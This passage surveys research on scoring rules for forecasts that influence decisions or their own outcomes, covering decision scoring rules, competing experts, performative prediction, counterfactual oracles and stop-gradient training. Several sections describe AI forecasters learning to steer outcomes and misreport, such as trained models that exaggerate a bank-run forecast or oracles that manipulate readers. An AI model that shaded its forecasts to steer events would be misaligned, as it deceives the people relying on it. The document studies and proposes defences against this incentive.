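Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, the lie raises the expert's expected score and halves the principal's chance of success. The principal can't detect it by checking her past forecasts, because she lies only about the action that the principal doesn't take. The actions taken, which she puts at 25%, succeed a quarter of the time, so her record looks perfectly calibrated.

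Boeken and colleagues describe a similar case on the roads. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there. Drivers switch to Route B, where she forecasts accurately, and nobody can test her claim about Route A.

With two actions, lying to get the worse one chosen raises the expert's expected score exactly when the two chances of success add up to less than 100%, because the worse action is then further from 50% and so easier to predict. If the chances are 90% and 60%, the expert has no reason to mislead anyone. If both actions are unlikely to succeed, such as treatments that work 20% and 5% of the time, the expert always expects a higher score from the worse one.

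The last column of the table shows that a success bonus works here too. It gives the expert a higher expected score for the action more likely to succeed, and she still does best to report that action's chance of success honestly. Othman and Sandholm prove that no *symmetric* rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike as the Brier and logarithmic rules do, can ensure both that the best action is chosen and that its forecast is honest, if a single expert forecasts and the principal always takes the action that looks best. Their result does not apply to the bonus, which favours one outcome, but the principal has to say in advance which outcomes are good. That is easy when the outcomes are success and failure, but much harder for a government comparing economic policies.

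*Decision markets*, which Hanson proposed in 1999, have a related problem. Each action has its own prediction market, and the principal takes the action with the highest forecast and cancels all trades in the other markets. Suppose the forecast chance of success is 80% for action A and 60% for action B, and a trader knows that A's true chance is only 50%. If she corrects A's forecast to 50%, the principal takes B and cancels her trade, so she earns nothing. If she lowers it only to 61%, the principal still takes A, and under the Brier rule she expects to earn 0.3² − 0.11², or about 0.078. She therefore leaves the forecast too high, and the principal takes the worse action.

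### What an adviser can be paid to reveal

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends one action and predicts its outcome, and they assume that the principal follows the recommendation. Their opening example shows how the Brier score can reward recommending a bad action. The best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Their version of the score is 1 minus the summed Brier loss, so an expert who predicts honestly expects to score 1 for recommending the bad action and 1/m for recommending the best one.

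Suppose a firm can launch a product or shelve it. If it launches, its profit is equally likely to be any whole number of millions of dollars from 0 to 10. If it shelves the product, it makes nothing. Launching makes $5 million on average, but an expert expects a score of only 1/11, or about 0.09, if she recommends it, compared with 1 if she recommends shelving.

The firm might add a share of the profit to the expert's score, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this cannot fully solve the problem. If a payment scheme always makes an honest recommendation the expert's best choice, it can give her a strict incentive to reveal the recommended action's expected utility, or average value to the principal, but nothing else about the outcome, such as how much it varies or how likely any particular result is.

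A scheme must pay the same, on average, for honest forecasts of any two actions with equal expected utility. Otherwise it can reward an expert for recommending the worse of two nearly equal actions. Suppose the firm could also sell the product's design for a guaranteed $5 million, equal to the launch's expected value, and the scheme pays more, on average, for an honest forecast of the sale than for one of the launch. If the sale instead has a 0.2% chance of collapsing and bringing in nothing, its expected value falls to $4.99 million, slightly less than the launch's. The expert's expected payment for recommending the sale barely changes, so she still earns more by recommending it, although the launch is now the better choice.

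That makes the expected-score curve G level across all outcome distributions with the same average, so the expert has no reason to distinguish between them. She can describe the launch as a guaranteed $5 million and expect the same payment as if she had described it correctly.

The theorem does not restrict forecasts of things the decision cannot affect. If the firm will see a competitor's price before it decides, it can score a forecast of that price with the ordinary Brier rule. Yes-or-no outcomes also cause no difficulty, because an action's expected utility then determines its probability of success.

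Oesterheld and Conitzer show that all the schemes that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. The simplest scheme gives her a fixed number of shares. She then wants the project to do as well as possible, but has no reason to say how well she expects it to do. The principal can find that out by selling shares to her at a rising price.

Suppose each share pays $1,000 per million dollars of profit, and the price starts at zero and rises steadily by $1,000 for every share she buys. If she recommends the launch, she expects each share to pay $5,000, so she buys five and stops when the price reaches $5,000. The five shares cost $12,500 in total and pay $25,000 on average, so her expected gain is $12,500. If she recommended an action worth $4 million, she would buy four shares and expect to gain only $8,000. Her advice is therefore honest, and others can infer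 what she thinks the project is worth from the price at which she stops. For a yes-or-no project, this kind of price schedule gives the same incentives as the Brier score with a success bonus.

McCarthy's plan to sell the weatherman the whole business relied on the same idea. Shares have the same main drawback on a smaller scale, because the expert loses the $12,500 she paid if the launch makes nothing. The principal must also be able to assign a number to the value of every outcome.

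Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers experts who care which decision the principal makes. Such an expert needs a larger stake to give honest advice. If the $4 million action would also bring the expert in the example a promotion worth $10,000, she would get $18,000 in all for recommending it and $12,500 for recommending the launch. The firm would have to offer more than twice as many shares at each price for honest advice to earn her more.

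When the principal consults several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that in general none of them may sell shares short, because anyone who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice. The principal also cannot reward experts according to how far they change its mind, as Hanson's market does by paying nothing to someone who agrees with the current forecast. Under the price schedule, an expert who confirms that the launch is worth $5 million expects the same $12,500 as one who has just discovered it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's reward in advance, according to how much the principal would pay for the kind of information that expert has.

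A principal can get more detail by dividing the work between experts. In one example, an expert who knows the best action recommends it and receives a share of the resulting utility, while another expert receives a Brier score for predicting what the action will lead to. The predictor cannot overrule the recommendation, so the event she predicts is fixed and the ordinary theory of scoring rules applies. However, the recommendation cannot draw on what she knows.

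### Randomising the decision

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues (2014) allow the principal to choose an action partly at random. The principal must give every action some chance of being chosen, and divides the score by the probability of choosing the action it took.

Suppose a firm takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the expert's expected score is

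0.9 × (score for the favoured action ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for the other action ÷ 0.1)

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two expected Brier scores. Honest reports have an expected score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375, whichever action the firm favours. If the expert reports 20% for the good action, her expected score falls by 0.09, and she gains nothing from influencing the firm's choice.

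Randomising without dividing by the probability would not be enough, because the lie would still score higher, at about −0.203 compared with about −0.244 for honest reports. Chen and colleagues prove that the division is necessary.

Unlike a share scheme, this method gives the expert a strict incentive to report the full distribution of outcomes for every action, including those the principal is unlikely to take. It also does not require stating what each outcome is worth, and it extends to markets with many traders.

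In return, the principal must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. In the example, this reduces the average chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. The firm could reduce the loss to a quarter of a percentage point by taking the worse action only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply the score for that action by 100, which makes payments larger and more erratic. If the expert honestly gave that action a 25% chance of success and it succeeded, her score would be −56.25.

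In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) adds that people often cannot commit to randomly taking a very bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. A hospital could hardly promise to give one patient in a hundred a treatment it expected to be fatal. When the forecaster is a machine-learning model, taking some actions with very small probability also requires very large amounts of training data, because the model rarely sees the outcomes of those actions. Boeken and colleagues note that a principal who doesn't know its own probabilities would need an unbiased estimate of the weights, and that it is unclear whether one exists.

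A principal who cannot randomise can instead ask one expert for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that this works for a broad class of principals' preferences, including maximising expected value.

### Making experts compete

Hudson's own solution, which appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025, is to ask at least two experts and pay each the difference between her score and the average score of the others. The payments always add up to zero. The entropy of the chosen action cancels out, as it does with relative scores in a tournament, so an expert gains nothing by steering the principal towards a predictable action.

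The principal also needs a rule for handling disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose two experts both know that the good action has a 50% chance and the poor one 25%. With Brier scores, there are three ways in which they might mislead the principal:

- One expert puts the good action at 20%, while the other is honest. The principal believes the honest forecast and takes the good action, and the liar's payment is −0.09.
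- Both put the good action at 20%, so the principal takes the poor one and each earns zero. Either of them could then switch to an honest 50%, which would make the principal take the good action and earn her 0.09.
- One expert puts the poor action at 60%, and the principal takes it. The other, who honestly put it at 25%, earns 0.35², or about 0.12, at the liar's expense.

None of these situations is stable, because some expert always does better by changing her report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and all the experts forecast it honestly. The experts have no incentive to lie about the other actions, though they have no strict incentive to be accurate about them. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum payment can achieve the result. Othman and Sandholm proved the task impossible for symmetric rules with a single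 expert.

If the principal does not want to ignore the less favourable forecast whenever two experts disagree, it can average their forecasts instead, provided that its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more experts, one honest expert may be unable to outweigh the others, so the guarantee requires either that groups of experts can coordinate or that the principal occasionally leaves one of them out of the average at random. Hudson also allows a principal to randomise only among actions it finds acceptable. The experts then forecast all those actions honestly, and the principal never has to take a disastrous one.

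A principal can choose among 1,000 actions in about ten steps by dividing them into halves, using the experts' forecasts to choose one half, and repeating with that half. Hudson shows that a single comparison is enough if another agent first predicts which action the principal will choose.

The main theorems assume that every expert knows the true probabilities, and the guarantee can fail without this assumption. Suppose one expert knows that the true chances are 50% for the good action and 25% for the poor one, while her rival believes and reports 40% and 45%. If she is honest, the principal takes the good action and she earns 0.1² = 0.01. If she also reports 40% for the good action, the principal takes the poor one because of her rival's 45%, and she earns 0.2² = 0.04. She earns more by hiding what she knows, for the same reason that a forecaster on Metaculus may prefer questions that attract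 weaker rivals. Hudson lists differences in the experts' information as a question for future work.

Hudson is mainly interested in forecasts by AI systems, where a developer can make two copies of one model compete and differences in information should matter less. The paper tests this in a small simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences favours the actions that look best according to the forecasts, but does not always choose the top one.

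Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes under the logarithmic rule. The training accounted for how each forecast would influence the principal, so it directly rewarded steering. One group of models received no correction. In a second group, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself. The copy made the same forecasts, so the difference in scores was always zero, but training could still improve the model's accuracy because it adjusted only the model. In a third group, each model produced two slightly different forecasts that competed with each other.

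The uncorrected models became the most accurate on the actions the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and at that point the principal's utility stopped improving. In both competing groups, both kinds of accuracy increased and the principal's utility kept rising.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for steering. Competition between two different forecasts worked faster and left the principal better off, possibly because the principal tried a wider range of actions during training. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier rule, averaged the forecasts, added more competitors or first trained the models on historical data. They show that competition can counteract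 a strong incentive to steer in a simple environment. Because Hudson built that incentive into the training, the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training would produce one.

### A small score on top of a share

Boeken and colleagues return to a single expert and a principal who always takes the action that looks best. They add a proper score to a utility payment. They avoid an apparent conflict with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem by assuming that the principal can rule out near-ties between actions, on which the theorem depends.

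Suppose the utility of each outcome lies between 0 and 1, and the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. It pays the expert

**Payment = utility obtained + Δ × proper score**

where the proper score also lies between 0 and 1. Misleading the principal into a worse action can raise the second term by at most Δ, but it lowers the first by more than Δ. The expert therefore wants the principal to take the best action. Once it does, the second term gives her a strict incentive to report the full distribution of its outcomes.

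In the product launch example, the utility is the profit divided by $10 million, and Oesterheld and Conitzer's Brier score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An honest expert then expects a score of 0.545 for the launch and 1 for shelving. If Δ is 0.3, the launch is worth about 0.66 to her (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.545), and shelving is worth only 0.3.

But the principal has to be right about the gap. Suppose the firm could also license the design for a guaranteed $4 million. The gap between licensing and launching is only 0.1, and with Δ still at 0.3, the expert expects 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 from licensing. She would steer the firm away from the launch, costing it $1 million on average. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might reasonably assume a large gap when considering a single high-risk, high-reward step, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign.

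A cautious principal can choose a smaller Δ, but this weakens the incentive to describe the outcomes correctly. When Δ is 0.3, an expert who reports that the launch is certain to yield $5 million lowers her expected payment by 0.136. When Δ is 0.05, which is small enough to allow for the licensing deal, the same report lowers it by only 0.023, and she may not think avoiding that loss is worth the effort of estimating eleven probabilities. The firm can strengthen the incentive by scaling up the whole payment, but it then has to give her a larger share of the profit.

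## Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it predicts, even if the forecaster doesn't act on the outcome herself and wasn't hired to advise on a decision. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably suffer a run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. In economics, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon asked in 1954 whether a public prediction could still be correct after people had reacted to it.

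Research on scoring rules for forecasts that affect their own outcomes drew on two lines of work in machine learning. The first concerns *oracle AI*, a proposed design in which powerful AI systems would only answer questions and make forecasts, in the hope that this would be safer than letting them act. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke argued in 2017 that an oracle could still manipulate people through its answers. The second began in 2020 with *Performative Prediction*, by Juan Perdomo and three colleagues, which studied models whose predictions change the data they are later tested on. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) combined the two by asking whether a proper scoring rule still gives a forecaster an incentive to report honestly when her report affects the outcome.

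Suppose that reporting r makes the true probability f(r). The forecaster knows the function f, but the principal does not. Her expected Brier score is then

**−f(r)(1 − f(r)) − (r − f(r))²**

The expected score is again minus the entropy minus the divergence, with f(r) in place of p. When the event's probability was fixed, the entropy was constant, and the forecaster could only improve her expected score by reducing the divergence. Now her report changes both, so she may accept some divergence to get lower entropy.

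Let f(r) be the true probability of the event when the forecaster reports r. A report is a *fixed point* if f(r) = r, which means that it is correct once its own effect is counted. If f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. If changing the report always changes the true probability by a smaller amount, there is exactly one fixed point.

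### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The probability of a run depends on the forecast as follows:

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The last term is zero when r is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper prints 10%, few readers panic and the chance of a run is 10%. If it prints 90%, many panic and the chance is 90%. The table shows the expected scores for these reports and three others.

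| Report | True chance of a run | Entropy (Brier) | Divergence (Brier) | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.074 | 0.007 | −0.081 | −∞ |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 | −0.090 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | −0.090 | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.060 | 0.001 | −0.061 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.051 | 0.003 | −0.054 | −∞ |

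Under the Brier rule, reporting that a run is certain gets a better expected score than any other report, including the three honest ones. The report is false, because the bank still has a 5.4% chance of avoiding a run. Compared with an honest report of 90%, it raises the divergence by 0.003 but lowers the entropy by 0.039.

Under the logarithmic rule, a report of 100% has an infinite expected loss, so her best report is about 97.3%, which makes the true chance 93.7%. The misreport is smaller than under the Brier rule, but the bank is in almost as much danger.

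### Two faults with different causes

The first fault in the example is that the scoring rule rewards some honest reports more than others. At a fixed point the divergence is zero, so the expected score is G(r), and the forecaster chooses the fixed point where G is highest. Under both rules, 10% and 90% tie and 60% comes last. G is strictly convex for any strictly proper rule, so a fixed point between two others can never be the best, and the forecaster always prefers the highest or the lowest. The score gives her no reason to avoid the one that ruins the bank's customers.

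A principal that wants a particular outcome can influence this choice with a payment that depends only on the outcome. If the newspaper adds 1 to the Brier score when there is no run, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.81 and an honest forecast of 90% has 0.01. The forecaster now wants to keep the bank safe. But her expected score is highest when she reports about 2%, and the true chance of a run is then about 8%, so she still misreports.

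This misreporting is the second fault, and it occurs even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose an event has an 80% chance if the forecaster reports 80%, and each percentage point she adds to her report raises the chance by 0.2 points. An honest report of 80% has an expected Brier score of −0.16. If she reports 90%, the true chance becomes 82% and her expected score rises to −0.1476 − 0.08² = −0.154, the highest any report can achieve.

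This happens because an honest forecaster has a stake in the outcome. Here, she scores 0.6 points more if the event happens. Raising her report slightly barely reduces its accuracy, because the divergence is flat at its lowest point, but it makes the outcome she wants more likely. In terms of tickets, she already holds some that pay out if the event happens, so she will overpay for another if buying it raises the value of the rest.

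She stops when the cost of a further exaggeration equals the gain. Setting the slope of her expected score to zero gives

**r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) ÷ G″(r)**

The left side is the misreport. On the right, f′(r) is her influence, G′(r) is her stake, and the curvature G″(r) measures how heavily the rule penalises errors near r. Under the Brier rule the misreport is f′(r)(r − ½), or 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the example. When her influence is zero, the misreport is zero and the ordinary theory of proper rules applies.

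### How often forecasters would misreport, and by how much

The formula shows why honesty is so rare. A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if the right side is zero, which means the forecaster has either no influence at that point or no stake there. Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, she has no stake only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a smooth distribution that favours no particular value or slope, the chance that either condition holds at such a fixed point is zero. They also show that for every strictly proper rule and every point between 0 and 1, there is some f that has that point as its only fixed point, but for which the forecaster does better by reporting something else.

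The formula also limits the size of the misreport. If moving the report by one point never moves the true probability by more than L points, the misreport is at most L/2 under the Brier rule and about 0.224L under the logarithmic rule. When L is 0.25, these limits are 12.5 and 5.6 percentage points. (Oesterheld and colleagues give figures √2 times as large, because they measure distance over the whole list of probabilities and so count the gap for both outcomes.)

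For yes-or-no events, they tested the limits on straight-line functions f and found that some cases reach them when the slope is at most ½. For example, with a slope of 0.25 and a fixed point at 83.3%, a forecaster under the Brier rule reports 100%, which makes the true chance 87.5%. Her error is 12.5 points, the most the limit allows. With slopes above ½, either 0% or 100% scores better than any report in between, so she always reports one of those two. The misreport then shrinks as her influence grows, because the true chance moves closer to her report.

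They also ran 1,000 simulations with five outcomes under the Brier rule. In each run, the true distribution was a mixture of five randomly generated distributions, and the forecast supplied the weights. They dropped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes. In the other 948, the distance between the best report and the truth had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven gives a distance of roughly 0.1. The best report was farther from the fixed point, at an average distance of 0.152.

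The misreport had a correlation of 0.31 with the strength of the forecaster's influence and 0.41 with the distance of the fixed point from an even split between the outcomes, at which her stake would be zero. The general limit on the error was far above the errors in these runs. The simulations show that sizeable misreports are common if influence takes this form, but the random mixtures are not based on data about how people respond to forecasts. In most of them the forecast has a large effect on the outcome, whereas many real forecasts have hardly any.

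### Penalties, and the question of what counts as honest

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks whether audits could keep forecasters honest. In his model, p is the probability of the event before anyone publishes a forecast, and the forecaster receives a penalty that grows with the distance between her report and p. He considers two ways a forecast can change the event's probability. In the *drift* model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the report, as when a forecast of inflation persuades people to buy early. In the *reversion* model, an extreme forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.

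Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule, reporting p is not optimal in either model unless p is 0, ½ or 1, however large the penalty. The penalty, like the divergence, has zero slope at the honest report, so a very small exaggeration adds almost no penalty. A penalty still reduces the misreport. In the earlier example with an 80% event and an influence of one-fifth, an expected penalty of five times the squared misreport lowers the best report from 90% to 81.1%.

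Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens and rely on the audit alone. She then has no stake in the outcome and minimises the penalty by reporting p. As Chan acknowledges, this assumes an auditor who can tell how far a report was from p, but such an auditor would have less need of a forecaster. He also acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

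In the reversion model, it is also unclear what counts as an honest report. If p is 80% and the forecaster reports 80%, the true chance falls to about 69%. Chan counts the 80% report as honest, but anyone who relied on it would be wrong by about 11 points. The fixed point, where the report equals the resulting chance, is about 73%. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard because a reader can act on them. In the drift model the two standards agree, since a report of p leaves the probability at p.

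Philosophers have a similar puzzle about beliefs that change the facts. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves imagines Emily, who can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If Emily is certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child is not there, all ten will come out.

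Under the Brier rule, Emily's accurate beliefs have an expected loss of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, all of it entropy. If she instead believes that the child she can see is not there, she loses 1 on that belief and nothing on the other ten, so her total loss is lower even though she knows the belief is false. Most people would say she should believe what she sees. Greaves compares theories of rational belief by what they imply about cases like this. Some evaluate a belief against the facts that would hold if she adopted it, as a score-maximising forecaster does, while others evaluate it against facts that are held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a single yes-or-no forecast is enough to create the conflict.

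### Scoring rules that limit steering

Since the misreport equals influence times G′/G″, a principal can reduce it by choosing a curve G whose slope is small compared with its curvature everywhere. With an exponential curve, G′(r) = eᵏʳ and G″(r) = keᵏʳ, so the ratio is 1/k at every point. If the forecaster's influence is at most L, the misreport is at most L/k, and the principal can make it as small as it likes by raising k. Oesterheld and colleagues use this construction to prove that, for yes-or-no events with a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some strictly proper rule brings the best report arbitrarily close to the truth.

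The exponential rule still makes the forecaster prefer one end of the scale. She wants the highest fixed point with a rising curve and the lowest with its mirror image, whose slope is −e⁻ᵏʳ. In the bank example, the newspaper should use the mirror image. With k = 20, the forecaster's best report is about 7.6%, and the true chance of a run is then about 9.2%.

The drawback is that the rule barely penalises errors in some parts of the scale. With k = 20, a small error near 10% is penalised about 22,000 times as heavily as one of the same size near 60%. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake in one region and a few cents in another, and a machine-learning model might never learn to predict well where the rewards are tiny. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. The ratio between the largest and smallest penalties must grow exponentially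 as the permitted error shrinks, even for probabilities between 25% and 75%.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The possible forecasts of three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a valley-shaped surface above it. With two outcomes, a forecaster can only move uphill or downhill, but with three she can also move along a contour, where G stays the same. This lowers her expected score only slightly if the contour is nearly straight. The proof finds a contour that encloses a circle in the middle of the triangle and touches the circle at some point. Near that point, the contour cannot bend more sharply than the circle.

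The forecaster then gains by misreporting if f responds to sideways movement in the report by raising the true distribution to a higher level of G. A steeper G, such as an exponential, does not help, because it changes the heights of the contours without making them bend more sharply. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest achievable error is at least proportional to that influence, but the constant in the proof is only about 0.013. The theorem therefore rules out perfect accuracy but leaves open whether some rule could do much better than the Brier rule.

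### Events for which no forecast is correct

If f jumps, there may be no fixed point. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example that suits an epidemic. The chance of a large outbreak is 80% if the authorities do nothing and 25% if they intervene, and they intervene whenever the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 25%, and any other forecast makes it 80%, so every forecast is wrong.

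Under the Brier rule, the best report is 50%, which scores −0.25 whether or not an outbreak occurs. At that forecast the authorities do not intervene, and the chance of an outbreak is 80%. No scoring rule could have produced a correct forecast here, because no correct forecast was possible.

The forecaster can avoid the problem by making a forecast for each response: 80% without intervention and 25% with it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects temperatures for several emission scenarios instead of predicting what governments will do. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast affects the outcome only through the variables it is conditional on. The epidemic forecast would not meet this condition if people also stayed at home because they had read it, since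 the chance of an outbreak without intervention would then depend on the forecast.

But a proper rule can give a false forecast a better expected score even when a correct forecast exists. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under one policy and a 25% chance under another. Officials choose the first policy if the forecasts are correct, and the second if the forecaster reports 40% for both. Honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of −0.25, while the false ones have a higher expected score of −0.1875 − 0.15² = −0.21. The false forecast is wrong even for the policy that officials adopt, whereas an adviser who steers a principal towards an easier-to-predict action can be accurate about the action taken.

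Boeken and colleagues generalise this into an impossibility theorem. A rule fails in some performative setting if a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. Boeken describes this as an "entropy gap", meaning that some events are easier to forecast than others. G cannot be constant for a strictly proper rule, so the usual strictly proper rules all have such a gap. The gap does no harm when the event is fixed, but it prevents these rules from working when there is no restriction on how forecasts can influence events.

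The theorem covers rules that score one forecaster on one outcome and are designed without knowledge of how people will react to the forecast. It doesn't apply to decision scoring rules, which assume that the principal always takes the action that looks best, or to Hudson's zero-sum scoring, which uses more than one forecaster. The repairs below take other approaches. One scores the forecaster only when nobody has read the forecast, another changes how a model learns, and the third uses more than one outcome.

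### Asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Before each forecast, a random device determines whether the answer will be published or erased unread. The oracle is scored only if its answer is erased. An unread answer cannot influence the outcome it is scored on, so an ordinary proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy.

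Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, and the newspaper erases 5% of the oracle's forecasts before printing. Only the erased forecasts are scored, so the expected score of a report r is 5% of what it would be on an event with a fixed 30% chance, which is highest at r = 0.3. The oracle has no reason to exaggerate, because a forecast can change the chance of a run only if it is printed.

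The disadvantage is that readers probably want a different probability from the one forecast. When the newspaper prints 30%, the chance of a run falls to 24.6%, so the printed figure is about five points too high for a reader deciding whether to withdraw money. This matters less to readers who want a warning of what will happen unless they act. The difference is much larger for an event that people can prevent, such as the outbreak, where a correct forecast of 80% could lead to an intervention that reduces the chance to 25%.

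The principal must also erase forecasts often enough for the score to matter, and each time it erases one, it loses the information the forecast contained. The missing forecast must not affect anyone either. If readers expect a forecast every Monday and see a blank space, they may worry about the bank.

### Training that treats the outcome as fixed

Developers of an AI forecaster choose the method of training as well as the score, and two methods that use the same score can lead to different forecasts. The slope of the expected score with respect to the report has two parts:

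G″(r)(f(r) − r) + f′(r)G′(r)

The first part pulls the report towards the truth, and the second rewards steering the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson analyse training that keeps only the first part, by treating the probability of the outcome as fixed when adjusting the forecast. Machine-learning software has a standard instruction for this, called a *stop-gradient*, which makes the program ignore one route by which a change in the forecast could affect the score.

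At a fixed point the first part is zero, so training with a stop-gradient, which uses only that part, would leave an honest 90% forecast of a bank run at 90%. Under the Brier rule, the second part is 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so training on the full slope would push the forecast up towards 100%.

The simplest version replaces each forecast with the probability that it produced, so the next report is f(r). In the bank example, reports that start at 50% move to 47.6% and continue down towards 10%. A start at 59% also leads to 10%, while a start at 61% leads to 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable because f has a slope of 1.225 there, which magnifies small deviations. The slopes at 10% and 90% are 0.4 and 0.64, so small deviations from those points shrink.

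The model no longer favours low-entropy fixed points, but the starting point determines whether the bank faces a 10% or a 90% chance of a run. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than letting the model choose, because the choice is not optimised for any goal, but they note that the resulting fixed point could still be bad. They would prefer an oracle that predicts only things it cannot influence. If a model does report fixed points, its owners could restrict it to questions with a single, acceptable fixed point.

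A common form of training already works this way. After the model makes a forecast, its parameters are adjusted so that it would have given the observed outcome a higher probability. On average, these adjustments follow only the first part of the slope. Training on historical data also gives no reward for steering, because new forecasts cannot alter old outcomes.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards steering the outcome if it treats the score as a reward and strengthens whichever forecasts scored highest. The model then learns that forecasting a bank run with certainty scores better than an honest 90%. Selection can have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains many models with a stop-gradient, lets them make real forecasts, and keeps the one with the best average Brier score. A model that happens to exaggerate will average −0.054 on bank runs and beat the honest ones, which average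 −0.09. Treutlein and Hudson give the similar example of an automated search for training settings. They also warn that a model may learn a goal other than the one its training rewarded, and pursue it on new questions.

The same distinction appears in *regret*, a common measure of learning that compares a forecaster's total score with the score of some better set of forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson evaluate the alternative forecasts on the outcomes that the forecaster's own reports brought about. They show that average regret then goes to zero in the long run exactly when average prediction error does. If one instead evaluates each alternative on the outcomes it would have caused, only a forecaster who steers outcomes can eliminate regret. Oesterheld and colleagues add that prediction markets end up close to fixed points if each trader is small, because a trader with little effect on the price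 has little to gain from using it to change the event.

### Scoring with two outcomes instead of one

The remaining fix is to remove the entropy from the score. Boeken and colleagues propose paying the forecaster according to an estimate of the divergence alone. A principal who sees only one outcome cannot make this estimate, because a bad score could come from a bad forecast or an unpredictable event. A principal who sees two independent outcomes of the same kind can separate these causes on average.

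Let y₁ and y₂ be two outcomes, each with probability p, that follow the same report r. The principal pays

**Score = −(r − y₁)(r − y₂)**

This is the simplest case of the estimate that Boeken and colleagues give for the Brier rule. Because the outcomes are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Each factor averages r − p, so

**Expected score = −(r − p)²**

The term −p(1 − p) is gone. The ordinary Brier score has this term because squaring r − y multiplies an outcome's random deviation by itself, which always gives a positive number. This score multiplies the deviations of two independent outcomes, and their product is zero on average.

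The score is −(1 − r)² if the event happens both times, −r² if it happens neither time, and r(1 − r), a positive number, if it happens once. Differing outcomes are a sign that the event is hard to predict, and the positive score compensates the forecaster for that difficulty. An honest forecaster of a coin scores −0.25 half the time and +0.25 the other half, so she averages zero, as does an honest forecaster of a 99% event.

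When the forecast is performative, p becomes f(r) and the expected score is −(r − f(r))². In the bank example, all three fixed points would score zero, and falsely reporting that a run is certain would score −0.003. This removes both faults, because the forecaster has no reason to misreport and no reason to prefer one fixed point to another. Boeken and colleagues prove that any unbiased estimate of the divergence from a strictly proper rule has this effect, provided that a correct forecast exists. For conditional forecasts, the guarantee covers the responses that occur.

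An indifferent forecaster has no reason to choose the safe fixed point either. The newspaper could break the tie with a small payment, but this would again give her a stake in the outcome. With a bonus of 0.03 for no run, her best report is about 8.7%, when the true chance of a run is about 9.5%.

With more than two outcomes, the estimate becomes more precise. If n outcomes follow the same report and a share q of them are positive, the estimated divergence is

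(r − q)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

Suppose a forecaster reports 50% and the event happens in three cases out of ten. The squared gap is 0.04. Subtracting the part expected from chance, 0.21/9 or about 0.023, leaves an estimate of 0.017. Such estimates can be noisy. If each report is scored on two outcomes, a forecaster who reports 60% for a fair coin loses only 0.01 on average, but her score on any one pair can range from −0.36 to +0.24. The noise does not affect which report has the best expected score, but a forecaster might need many rounds to notice the difference.

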